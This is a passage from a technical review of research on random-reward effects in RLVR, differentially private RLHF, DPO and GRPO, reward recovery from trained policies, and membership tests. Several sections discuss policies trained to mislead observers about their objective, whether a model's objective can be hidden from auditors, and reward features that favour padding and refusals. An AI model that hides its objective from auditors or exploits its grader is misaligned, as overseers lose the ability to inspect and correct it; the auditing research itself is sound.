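Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the problems and answers together. In Llama, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons. However, for these internal tests they counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before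 training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format made the untrained model perform much worse, and that training mostly restored the score it had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

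#### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues think the result depends on how often the model is already right. In training without clipping, a version of Llama trained to imitate the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not improve in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also made no clear progress when it trained on harder competition problems.

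These results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but they don't rule out memorization. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the model it imitated show signs of having seen MATH-500.

Their theory also does not explain why accuracy rises with random rewards. It measures how much of the reward that belongs to correct answers is lost when rewards are random. In a group of 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 units if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, which helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models. In both cases, though, the loss equals everything that correct answers would have gained under clean rewards, so random rewards do not favour correct answers on average.

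Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### How much reward information a gain needs

Coin-flip rewards contain no information about which answers are correct or what the designer wants, but on MATH-500 they produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A benchmark score can therefore rise substantially without any information from the rewards, if the model already gained the ability or learned the answers in pretraining. Shao and colleagues caution in the 2026 revision of their paper that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

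The advantage of correct rewards was clearer on problems whose answers the model could not have memorized. Besides the random arithmetic, Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended. Correct rewards did clearly better than the other reward rules, which changed the model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

A run at J = 0 is therefore a useful control for any test of noisy rewards. In the programming experiments this run gained only 0.6 points, and in Lv and colleagues' experiment it gained nothing, so most of the improvement at higher J in those two studies depended on information from the rewards. If a study reports only that a Qwen model improved under heavy noise, readers can't tell how much of the gain depended on that information.

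Random rewards do little to teach an objective in secret, because they can only strengthen what the model already tends to do. If the model is equally likely to use any of several writing styles after pretraining, the rewards still have to convey which one the designer wants, as in the earlier example with 16 actions.

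## Experiments with differentially private training of language models

The runs with false verdicts show that training tolerates a lot of noise, but most of them offered no useful privacy guarantee. Other researchers fix a privacy budget before training. They protect different records (a label, a whole comparison, everything one person labelled, or a training problem), so a budget of 8 can mean much stronger protection in one experiment than in another.

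### Private PPO and private reward models

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Fan Wu and colleagues ran all three stages of RLHF under differential privacy. They used DP-SGD for the initial fine-tuning on example responses, for the reward model, and for a private version of PPO that generated one response per prompt. In the PPO stage they trained only adapters, so fewer parameters needed noise. Jiang and colleagues observe that private alignment methods have typically been used on small models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, which have millions of parameters rather than billions.

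If two private stages use the same comparisons, their privacy budgets add up. If the developer gives each stage different comparisons, each can use the full budget but learns from only part of the data. Cho and Sun simulated the effect on performance, using a simplified PPO-like update as the second stage. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 2 and a moderate KL penalty, the two-stage method fell short of the best policy by 0.055, compared with 0.020 when only the reward model was private. With ε = 1 and a strong penalty, the two-stage method ended slightly further from the best policy than the untrained reference policy was, and private DPO ended almost five times as far from the best policy as the reference policy was.

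Cho and Sun also tested their method on a language model, Gemma-2B-IT, with 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. Each record is a whole comparison, including the text. They froze the model and used DP-SGD to train a single linear layer that turns the model's internal features into a score. The table shows how often each method gave the preferred response the higher score in 8,000 test comparisons.

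| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model and private PPO-like update | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The comparison favours the reward model. Its score is the reward itself, while the score for the other two methods is the log-probability of the whole response, which tends to be lower for longer responses whatever the policy has learned. The table also has no results without privacy, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy. Quadrupling the privacy budget raised accuracy by less than one point, and Cho and Sun think the frozen features limit accuracy more than the noise does.

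Cho and Sun illustrate the resulting policy with one prompt, in which a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. The private reward model selected from several Gemma responses. It chose an invented number when there were two or four candidates and a refusal, which the annotator had also preferred, when there were eight or more.

### Protecting everything one person labelled

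An annotator usually labels many comparisons, and a privacy guarantee that covers each label separately protects the annotator less as the number of labels grows. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of a person's labels together and treats the text as public.

Randomized response works poorly for this goal. In the summarization experiment, 1,800 simulated users each supply 50 labels. A total privacy budget of 8 per user allows only 0.16 per label, so randomized response keeps 54% of labels and flips the rest. The 90,000 noisy labels are then equivalent to about 570 clean ones, by the formula for effective sample size. With a total budget of 3, they are equivalent to about 80.

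Zhang and colleagues instead add the noise while training the reward model. At each step, their algorithm draws a batch of users and computes the average gradient over each user's labels. A noisy test checks whether most of these averages are close together, and training stops if they aren't. If they are, the algorithm tends to drop users whose averages are far from the rest, then averages the remaining ones and adds Gaussian noise. This noise is scaled to the small distance between typical users' averages, which shrinks as each user supplies more labels, whereas ordinary user-level DP-SGD scales its noise to a fixed clipping limit.

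They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and to write positive film reviews. Their method did better than randomized response and two forms of DP-SGD on both tasks, but its results depended heavily on the privacy budget, ε. GPT-4 compared summaries from the privately trained Gemma-2-2B with those from the same model before the preference stage. The privately trained model won 63% of the time at ε = 8 but only 39% at ε = 3, so training at the smaller budget had made the summaries worse.

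The advantage over user-level DP-SGD also depends on the privacy budget. With 50 labels per user, the measured noise was 0.19 against 0.75 for user-level DP-SGD at ε = 8, and 0.46 against 1.18 at ε = 3. At ε = 1, the advantage disappeared, with noise of 2.43 against 2.40.

### Why a preference label moves the gradient along one line

Jiang and colleagues protect only a single preference label, so they can train much larger models with smaller privacy budgets. Their method, PrivDPO, relies on a property of the DPO loss.

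Suppose an annotator compares responses A and B. DPO reads an implied reward for each from the policy and uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate p, the probability that A wins. The loss is −log p if the annotator chose A and −log(1 − p) if the annotator chose B. Let v be the gradient of log π(A|x) − log π(B|x), which is the direction in which the parameters must move to make A more likely relative to B. One step of training then moves the parameters in proportion to

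(1 − p) · βv if the annotator chose A, and

−p · βv if the annotator chose B.

The direction v depends only on the text and the current model, so the label affects only how far to move along v and which way. The two possible multiples of βv always differ by 1. If p = 0.6, they are 0.4 and −0.6.

PrivDPO randomizes only the number that multiplies each example's gradient, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. With p = 0.6 and ε = 1, this number is always either 0.98 or −1.18. It is 0.98 with probability 73% if the annotator chose A, and −1.18 with probability 73% if the annotator chose B. Its average is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, the same as without privacy. The trainer multiplies each example's loss by a random factor, so it never has to compute a separate gradient for each example. For a model with 32 billion parameters, each such gradient would take over 100 gigabytes of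 memory.

Apart from a constant factor, PrivDPO's update is the same as randomized response followed by the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. PrivDPO therefore reveals the same noisy label as ordinary randomized response, and its advantage comes from correcting for flipped labels.

PrivDPO draws fresh noise each time it uses a comparison, so Jiang and colleagues train for only one pass. The equivalence also suggests that a trainer could easily make any number of passes at the same ε by storing the noisy labels and using the corrected loss.

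### PrivDPO on models from 3 to 32 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues trained on an Anthropic dataset of about 161,000 comparisons. The first table shows reward accuracy, the percentage of test comparisons in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the response people preferred.

| Model | Randomized response, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomized response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | DPO without privacy |
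|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 59.0 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 66.2 |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO loses between 1.2 and 2.7 points. The loss is this small partly because the dataset is large. At ε = 1, its 161,000 labels are about as informative as 34,000 clean ones. At ε = 0.5, they are about as informative as 9,700 clean ones, and the loss grows to between 5.1 and 5.6 points.

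Part of the loss may come from the fine-tuning done before DPO. Developers usually fine-tune a model on the preferred responses, which would reveal the labels, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned equally on both responses in each pair for the private runs. They used the standard method for the runs without privacy.

The second table shows reward accuracy for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes at ε = 0.5.

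| Parameters | Randomized response | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.1 | 65.6 |
| 32 billion | 55.5 | 65.2 |

PrivDPO works at all four model sizes and takes hardly any longer than ordinary DPO. The paper gives no results without privacy for the three larger models, so we don't know how much adding privacy reduces their performance. Most results come from a single run, and reward accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the difference at 3 billion parameters could be due to chance.

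Reward accuracy may understate how much differential privacy reduces response quality. When GPT-4.1 compared responses at ε = 0.5, PrivDPO won against ordinary DPO 40% of the time with Pythia, 43% with Llama and 49% with Qwen.

DP-SGD did far worse, even with a much larger privacy budget. At ε = 16, it raised the reward accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 55%, compared with 64% for training without privacy, and training took six times as long. DP-SGD also protects the prompt and both responses, so its worse results reflect both the protection of text and a less suitable algorithm.

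### Private synthetic data

Developers can also generate a differentially private synthetic dataset and then train on it as usual. Da Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a text generator on users' instructions under differential privacy, sampled synthetic instructions from it and used those for ordinary alignment. Charlie Hou and colleagues (2025) used preference optimization to improve private synthetic data when the original data is spread across many devices. Because of the post-processing rule, developers can train any number of models on such synthetic data without using more of the privacy budget.

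A useful synthetic dataset reproduces the general patterns of the original, so this method doesn't hide an objective either.

Synthetic data is also hard to use for RLVR. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) point out in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that a synthetic mathematics problem does not come with a verified answer for a program to check against.

### Private GRPO

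In RLVR, the confidential part may be the training problems, such as exam questions with an answer key or customer-support cases with known outcomes. There are no preference labels to protect and no reward model to which a developer could add noise. Tests can already detect which problems an unprotected model trained on. Zhao and colleagues offer what they believe is the first differential privacy guarantee for RLVR.

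A record in their method is a problem and its reference answer. The checking program is public. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Every problem enters the round independently with a small probability, chosen so that about 128 take part.
2. The policy writes eight answers to each problem. The program checks them, and GRPO normalizes the rewards within the group as usual. The normalized rewards are called advantages.
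3. The algorithm combines the gradients from all eight answers into one gradient for the problem and clips it once, to a length of 0.055.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise, divides by 128 and updates the adapter.

The eight answers to a problem have to count as one record because they depend on each other. Changing one answer's reward changes the advantages of the other seven. If the algorithm clipped each answer separately, removing a problem could change the sum by eight times the clipping limit, and the noise would have to be eight times as large. With one clip per problem, developers can generate as many answers as they like without weakening the guarantee. GRPO must also normalize rewards only within each group. Normalizing over the whole batch would let one problem affect the gradients of others, which would break the guarantee.

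The guarantee covers every version of the adapter's weights during training and holds even if an attacker knows all the other problems. The main experiments use ε = 8, which gives a weak formal guarantee. A test that wrongly flags one absent problem in 10,000 can detect at most about 30% of the problems that were present. If the test may wrongly flag one in 100, the guarantee hardly limits how many it can detect. The stated ε doesn't account for the pilot runs that Zhao and colleagues used to choose their settings.

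#### The control with no reward signal

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three sets of just under 7,000 problems each: MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). To isolate the effect of the rewards, they also trained a control. Its training generates and checks answers, clips and adds noise in the same way, but sets every advantage to zero before computing the gradient, so only the noise and the KL penalty can change the policy.

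They compared private GRPO with two kinds of private imitation at the same budget. One trains on the starting model's own correct answers and the other on the reference solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over two or four runs. The CommonsenseQA scores come from a second scoring method that accepts any clearly stated final answer.

| | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
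|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | 70.7 | 66.7 |
| Control with advantages set to zero | 48.9 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| Private imitation of the model's own correct answers | 49.3 | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Private imitation of reference solutions | 48.6 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Private GRPO | 51.6 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
| Gain from private GRPO, in points | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Gain from GRPO without privacy, in points | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
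| Share of the gain that private GRPO keeps | 85% | 90% | 45% |

The control stayed close to the starting model, so noise, clipping and the KL penalty did not produce the improvement. Private GRPO beat the control by 2.65 points on MATH (95% interval 1.79 to 3.51) and 3.24 points on GSM8K (95% interval 1.61 to 4.89), and it scored higher in every run.

The control does not rule out the effect that Shao and colleagues found with random rewards, because coin-flip rewards still produce non-zero advantages and the control has none. A run with shuffled rewards would show how much of the gain depends on rewarding the correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues list it as future work. GRPO's clipping of probability changes is one proposed cause of the random-reward effect, but it never happens here because they make only one update from each batch of answers.

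About half the gain on MATH comes from how the answers are formatted. The main scoring method accepts only boxed answers. When clear unboxed answers also count, the lead over the control falls from 2.65 to 1.34 points. The policy did no better on problems where the starting model had already boxed its answer, so the gain came from problems where it hadn't.

#### How reliable the 85% and 90% are

The runs without privacy used different settings for MATH and GSM8K, including a larger adapter and many more updates, with only one run for each. The shares of 85% and 90% are therefore rough estimates, and Zhao and colleagues give no intervals for them.

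On GSM8K, runs that kept the private settings but removed the noise improved less than the private runs, gaining 2.3 points with clipping and 0.8 without it. Zhao and colleagues chose the learning rate for noisy training, and it was probably too high without noise, so this result doesn't show that privacy helps. A well-tuned run without privacy might gain more than any of these, which would mean that privacy reduces the gain more than it appears to.

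A stricter privacy budget had little effect on MATH accuracy. In an earlier set of runs, accuracy was 0.57 points lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.19 points to a gain of 0.06. The eightfold cut in ε required only about twice as much noise.

#### Why CommonsenseQA lost more

Zhao and colleagues suggest that private training falls further behind non-private training when the model has more to learn. On MATH and GSM8K, training without privacy gained only three to four points. On MATH, it made no clear progress between updates 900 and 3,494, so this small model may have been close to its limit. Private training could achieve most of such a small gain in 50 or 100 updates. On CommonsenseQA, training without privacy gained 10.5 points, and private training gained less than half as much in 100 noisy updates.

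The noise slows each update because the optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. On the mathematics tasks, the noise vector is eight to nine times as long as the largest possible signal from the problems, so AdamW divides by a much larger number and the policy moves less in the useful direction. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. Running more of these noisy updates might also close part of the gap on CommonsenseQA, although each would need more noise to keep ε the same.

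The imitation results fit a related explanation. On CommonsenseQA, where the reference solution is a four-token statement of the correct option, private imitation did as well as private GRPO. On the mathematics tasks, most of a reference solution consists of intermediate steps, so the final answer contributes only a small part of the gradient, which the algorithm then clips.

### What the noise leaves exposed

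A policy can learn from a signal much shorter than the noise because the noise is spread over 4.6 million parameters, so very little of it lies along any one direction. With the settings for MATH, one problem can shift the sum of gradients in any one direction by about two standard deviations of the noise in that direction. If all 128 problems in a round shift the sum in the same direction, the total shift can be about 264 standard deviations. These are upper limits, since real gradients are shorter or point in different directions, but they show why the noise can obscure a single problem and still leave a shared rule easy to learn.

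The program that graded CommonsenseQA answers during training recognized an answer only if it was in a certain form. By this standard, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 70.8% under private GRPO and stayed at 46.0% in the control. Most of the rise came from the policy putting its answers in that form. The policy had learned one of the grader's requirements from the rewards at ε = 8, and anyone who reads its answers can see that requirement.

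In this study, the format and the rest of the grading rule were public. If the rule had been secret, the guarantee would not have protected it, because a different rule could change the rewards on thousands of problems. With ε = 8 and δ of about 1 in 70,000, the allowance for failure under group privacy is 0.04 for two problems. For three, it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer sets any limit.

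PrivDPO has a smaller ε but the same gap. If the designer's view on one issue determines 100 of the labels, someone who sees the noisy labels at ε = 0.5 can identify that view over 99% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues calculate reward accuracy by deriving the implied reward from the policy and checking whether it agrees with people's choices on new comparisons. A private policy that scores almost as well as an ordinary one therefore reveals almost as much about the annotators' general preferences. Cho and Sun's method produces an explicit reward model, which anyone who has it can use to score any response. In both cases, a small loss of accuracy means that the trained model still reveals the objective, so it can't be evidence that an objective can be hidden with little loss of accuracy.

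The user-level guarantee comes closest to protecting an objective, because it protects all of a person's labels at once. If one designer supplied every label, the protected record would be the objective itself, and at a small ε the policy would have to behave almost identically whatever the designer preferred. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward model learns what 1,800 users have in common.

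Zhao and colleagues' method could in principle hide a grading rule if the noise were large enough. The noise would have to be 128 times larger to make a change that affects all 128 problems in a round as hard to detect as a change in one. Even that would not keep ε at 8, because a given problem is used in only about one round in 55, while the grading rule affects every round. None of these experiments used that much noise, so they don't measure how much hiding an objective would reduce the model's performance.

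## Attempts to recover the reward from a trained policy

A direct way to test whether a trained policy keeps its reward secret is to see how much of the reward someone can reconstruct from it. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) ran this test on policies trained under differential privacy. It concluded that the privacy guarantees failed to protect the reward, but the experiment has no control that could support that conclusion.

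### Reconstruction in 24 grid worlds

The tasks were versions of Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses an icy grid to reach a goal and starts again if it falls into a hole. Prakash and colleagues drew 24 maps, half 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10, and some had extra high-reward squares. As in Wang and Hegde's work, the guarantee compares whole reward functions. Here two functions are neighbours if the sum of their squared differences over all grid squares is at most 1.

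The study covers eight private algorithms of three kinds:

- Value iteration computes the value of every square on a known map by repeated updates. The private version adds Gaussian noise to each update.
- Deep Q-learning estimates the values with a neural network. Three versions add noise to the gradients, as in DP-SGD, and a fourth uses Wang and Hegde's functional noise.
- PPO has three versions, all with noisy gradients in the network that chooses the actions.

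Each algorithm ran ten times on every map at each of nine privacy settings (eight values of ε from 0.1 to 10, and no privacy), for a total of 17,280 runs.

The attacker in this study knows the map's dynamics and the policy but not the rewards. An inverse reinforcement learning program finds a reward function for which the policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and it selects for small rewards when several functions fit. Prakash and colleagues rescaled the true and reconstructed rewards and measured the distance between them in three ways. They also counted the squares where the reconstructed reward had a different sign from the true one.

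Prakash and colleagues found no tendency for the error in the reconstructed reward to grow as ε shrank, on any measure or either grid size. The error should have grown if the noise hid the reward. Errors were also similar for agents trained without privacy. The agents earned similar returns, except those trained with functional noise, which earned much less. Reconstruction was most accurate for value iteration and least accurate for Q-learning.

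### Did the privacy fail?

The conclusion agrees with the theory at large privacy budgets. A budget of 10 hardly limits what the policy reveals even about neighbouring rewards, and the guarantee is even weaker for most changes of objective, because they separate the rewards by many steps.

The conclusion is hard to believe at the smallest budget, ε = 0.1, because of the amount of noise. For Q-learning and PPO, its standard deviation was 5.4 at ε = 1, 150 at ε = 0.105 and 94,229 at ε = 0.1. The algorithm splits each batch into five groups and clips each group's gradient to a length of at most 1, so a whole batch can contribute at most 5. At ε = 0.1, the noise on every parameter was therefore about 19,000 times the largest possible signal.

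More training would not have made the signal stand out from the noise. Over 3,000 updates (15 epochs of 200), a signal that always points the same way grows 3,000-fold and the noise grows only about 55-fold, but the noise is still over 300 times as large as the signal. A network trained this way is almost entirely random, so an attacker can't learn the reward from it.

If the error is still the same as without noise, the attack or the distance measures were most likely uninformative. The error without noise may already have been as large as for an unrelated reward. Alternatively, the noise may never have affected the policies as intended. The similar returns fit either explanation, since a random network should not perform as well as a trained one unless the return hardly depends on learning.

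The repeated runs also raise doubts, because in two examples at ε = 0.5 the reconstructed reward for each square had a variance of practically zero (about 10⁻¹⁹) between runs. Independent noise should have produced different policies. Either the runs reused the same noise (the paper reports a fixed random seed), or the noise did not change the policies, or the attack reconstructed the same reward from different policies.

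The privacy budgets stated for value iteration are doubtful. The paper's noise levels match the standard formula for releasing one noisy result, but fresh noise keeps the values from settling, so a run can continue to its limit of 10,000 updates. At a nominal ε of 1, that many updates add up to an ε of more than 30. To avoid this, the paper relies on a proof that changing the reward by one step moves the final values by at most 1.05. But the proof divides an inequality by a negative number without reversing it, and at the paper's discount of 0.99, a reward that the agent can collect at every time step adds 100 times its size to the value.

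The distance measures can also make an attack appear to have failed when it has recovered everything that matters about the reward. In a task that never ends, on 25 squares where one is worth 1 and the rest 0, subtracting 1 from every reward does not change which policies are better. After rescaling, however, the original and shifted reward functions are as far apart as two uncorrelated ones.

Several of the maps reconstructed from value iteration clearly show an obstacle or the most rewarding areas, which is some evidence that the attack worked. The weak guarantee for value iteration could explain this.

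A control could distinguish between these readings by running the attack on policies that contain no information about the true reward, such as a uniformly random policy or one trained on another map's rewards. If the reconstruction error is no larger than for ordinary policies trained without privacy, the attack is uninformative. If it is clearly larger, and independently noised policies at ε = 0.1 still give small errors, the private training has failed to hide the reward.

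A simpler check, using the existing runs, would be to test whether each reconstruction is closer to the rewards of its own map than to those of the other 11 maps of the same size. Random guessing would succeed one time in 12, or about 8%. If all 12 reward functions are within ten steps of each other, a correct guarantee at ε = 0.1 limits any attacker to a success rate of about 20%, so a higher rate would prove that the guarantee did not hold. Without such a check, the study can't show whether differential privacy protects rewards.

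### Policies trained to mislead the observer

Chirra and colleagues cite this study as a reason to prefer deception to noise. Their agent follows an "anti-reward", which is high where the best policy rarely goes, while keeping its expected true reward above a minimum.

In their small example, an agent chooses between three final states worth 1, 2 and 3. A nearly optimal policy usually picks the third. The anti-reward is the negative logarithm of that policy's probabilities, which gives 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. With a floor of 2, the agent could always choose the middle state or split its choices evenly between the best and the worst. An observer who takes this behaviour at face value would conclude that the middle state is the best in the first case and the worst in the second.

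This is the trajectory version of the method. The visits version instead compares how often the two policies take each action in each state.

Chirra and colleagues tested both versions against functional noise and against the most random policy that meets a reward floor. They prove that this policy reveals how the reward ranks all policies. The observer knew how often the agent took each action in each state. The table compares the recovered reward with the true one, first by correlation and then by EPIC distance. EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after potential shaping is removed, so a perfect match scores 0 and unrelated rewards score 0.71.

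| Method | Random problems | Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most random policy above a floor | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.77, 0.29 | 0.90, 0.15 |
| Functional noise | 0.31, 0.58 | 0.09, 0.67 | 0.11, 0.67 |
| Misleading, trajectory version | 0.30, 0.58 | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.05, 0.72 |
| Misleading, visits version | 0.67, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.57 |

The first row shows that this attack can recover a reward, a check that Prakash and colleagues lacked. With functional noise, the same attack recovered almost nothing on the two grids. This is evidence against the view that noise leaves the reward exposed.

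The data don't establish whether the trajectory version or functional noise hides the reward better. The trajectory version leads by only 0.01 to 0.06 in correlation, and the table gives no confidence intervals. But in a second set of results in the same paper, the trajectory version's correlation was 0.58 on random problems and 0.17 on Frozen Lake, both higher than for functional noise.

The misleading policies also did worse than the most random policy in a network-security task, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.46 compared with 0.09. This contradicts the paper's statement that its method did better in every environment.

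The table omits the reward each policy earned, which matters because a policy that has learned nothing reveals nothing about the reward function. In one of the paper's plots, the reward earned under functional noise varies widely between runs, while the misleading policies always earn at least their required minimum.

Someone who knows the method and has a short list of possible objectives could still find the true one by computing the misleading policy for each and comparing it with the observed policy.

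### Reward models recovered from language models

In two studies of language models, researchers trained a policy on a reward model they already had, then tried to recover the reward from the policy. They did this to develop ways of auditing models, not attacking them.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then trained a single linear layer on top of the model's internal features to score the trained model's outputs above toxic ones. The recovered reward distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

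These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original reward model. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the original did, so part of their accuracy must have come from another source. The researchers had already sorted the training examples into toxic and harmless, which gave the method information about toxicity. The policy must also have contributed, because the reward recovered from the smaller model was no better than chance when the original training had gone badly.

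Retraining gives better evidence that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered a useful reward. When they trained a fresh copy of the smaller model on it, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, while the original reward lowered it to 6.7%. For the larger model, both rewards lowered the probability by only about 1.5 points, from 23.7%.

The method doesn't identify a unique reward function. Of the 60 reward models it produced, one per round of fitting, eight classified sentences about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalized toxicity or rewarded harmless text. An observer could therefore learn that the designer dislikes toxicity without learning how much.

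In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the larger Llama-2-7B and compared the recovered reward directly with the original. For each prompt, they sampled one response from the trained model and four from the model before RLHF, then fitted a reward network to pick out the trained model's response. In theory, the best such network estimates log(π/π₀), the same quantity that reveals the reward under a KL penalty, so an observer can approximate it from samples without seeing any probabilities.

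The experiment was repeated with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both scores ranked pairs of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time. New policies trained on the recovered rewards achieved 96% to 99% of the original improvement. A judge preferred the new policies' answers to the original policies' answers 46% to 49% of the time.

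Even 5,000 pairs of responses revealed a lot about the reward, giving a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.89 with 50,000 pairs and improved little beyond that.

The recovered rewards also rewarded behaviour that the designers had not intended to encourage. Beigi and colleagues broke each reward into features and, using known examples of exploitation, found 22 that rewarded padding, repetition and other forms of length, and another 19 that rewarded refusals and hedging. Their method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it works best when the auditor already suspects a particular flaw.

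Neither study tested a defence against reward recovery. Joselowitz and colleagues added noise to the recovered reward, which shows how robust that reward is but not whether noise during training would have prevented its recovery. Beigi and colleagues compared clipped rewards and a stronger KL penalty as ways to reduce exploitation, but did not measure how well the original reward could be recovered from the resulting policies.

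Jiang and colleagues' work on DPO with private labels comes closest to such a test. In it, the reward implied by the policy was almost as accurate at ε = 1 as without privacy.

### Tests for single records

Membership tests check only whether a particular record was in the training data. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

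Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested models trained on human comparisons. For each comparison, they measured how much this training had changed the likelihood of the preferred response and of the rejected one. A large difference between the two changes suggested that the comparison was in the training data.

For Mistral-7B trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the AUC was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO, probably because only DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The PPO model also earned a higher reward, so the more private method performed at least as well in this experiment. The test covered only the policy, and a developer who also releases the reward model may still expose the comparisons.

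On IMDB film reviews, where the preferred response was the more positive one, Mistral-7B learned to tell preferred from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of one pass through the data. Yet the membership test reached an AUC of only 0.56 with DPO. Anyone with the policy could see that it favours positive reviews, but they could hardly tell which comparisons it was trained on.

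A low AUC on a membership test is no evidence that the designer's objective is hidden. The test detects only the difference in the policy's behavior between training comparisons and new ones. A policy that has learned a general preference makes the preferred response more likely in both, so the better the objective generalizes, the less the test can detect it.

#### Traces of training problems

With verifiable rewards, the policy writes its own answers, so it has no fixed response to memorize. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that membership tests designed for fixed responses scored between 0.50 and 0.65. They instead compared each model before and after training, measuring changes in how often it solved a problem and in the probabilities of its words.

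The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across two training algorithms (GRPO and a variant called DAPO) and two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. When Liu and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 problems not used in training, they still detected 7% to 15% of the training problems.

The traces were strongest where the model had learned something. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the AUC was 0.88 on problems where its success rate had changed or was still mixed, 0.66 on problems it never solved, and 0.53 on problems it had always solved. The last figure fits GRPO's design, in which groups of answers with equal rewards have no effect.

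Traces also built up gradually during training. The test performed near chance at first and improved as the model began to do better on training problems than on new ones. A full run made 60 passes through the problems, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' private runs a problem came up about twice in 100 updates. Shorter training probably leaves fainter traces even without privacy protection.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026), a smaller study, also found such traces to be faint. It mixed 64 test problems into 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B. After training, the model solved 17.0% of those problems and 8.8% of 64 similar ones it had not seen, a gap of 8.2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 15.9). Supervised training on the answers left a much stronger trace.

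Problems that the model saw in pretraining can distort the results of such tests, as they did in the dispute over random rewards. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore includes synthetic problems and problems from a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, so that any trace must come from reinforcement learning.

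Liu and colleagues tested several defences. A stronger KL penalty usually made little difference, and clearly reduced detection only in one case where the model had also almost stopped learning. Adding noise to the model's outputs helped slightly. Having another model paraphrase the answers lowered the AUC for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model from 0.75 to 0.59, but this helps only against someone who sees just the text.

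Liu and colleagues did not test differentially private training. Zhao and colleagues provide a formal guarantee for RLVR, but at ε = 8 it would permit higher detection rates than Liu and colleagues found in unprotected models. The noise may still reduce detection in practice. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful attack proves that information leaks, but only a proof can set an upper limit on the leakage, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. This also applies to attempts to reconstruct a reward.

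### What the trained model can report about its grader

In all these experiments, an outsider examines the policy. None of them tested how the noise or coarseness of the rewards affects a trained model's description of its grader. Højmark and colleagues used documents to give their model its beliefs about the grader, so their result doesn't show how much a model would learn from the rewards.

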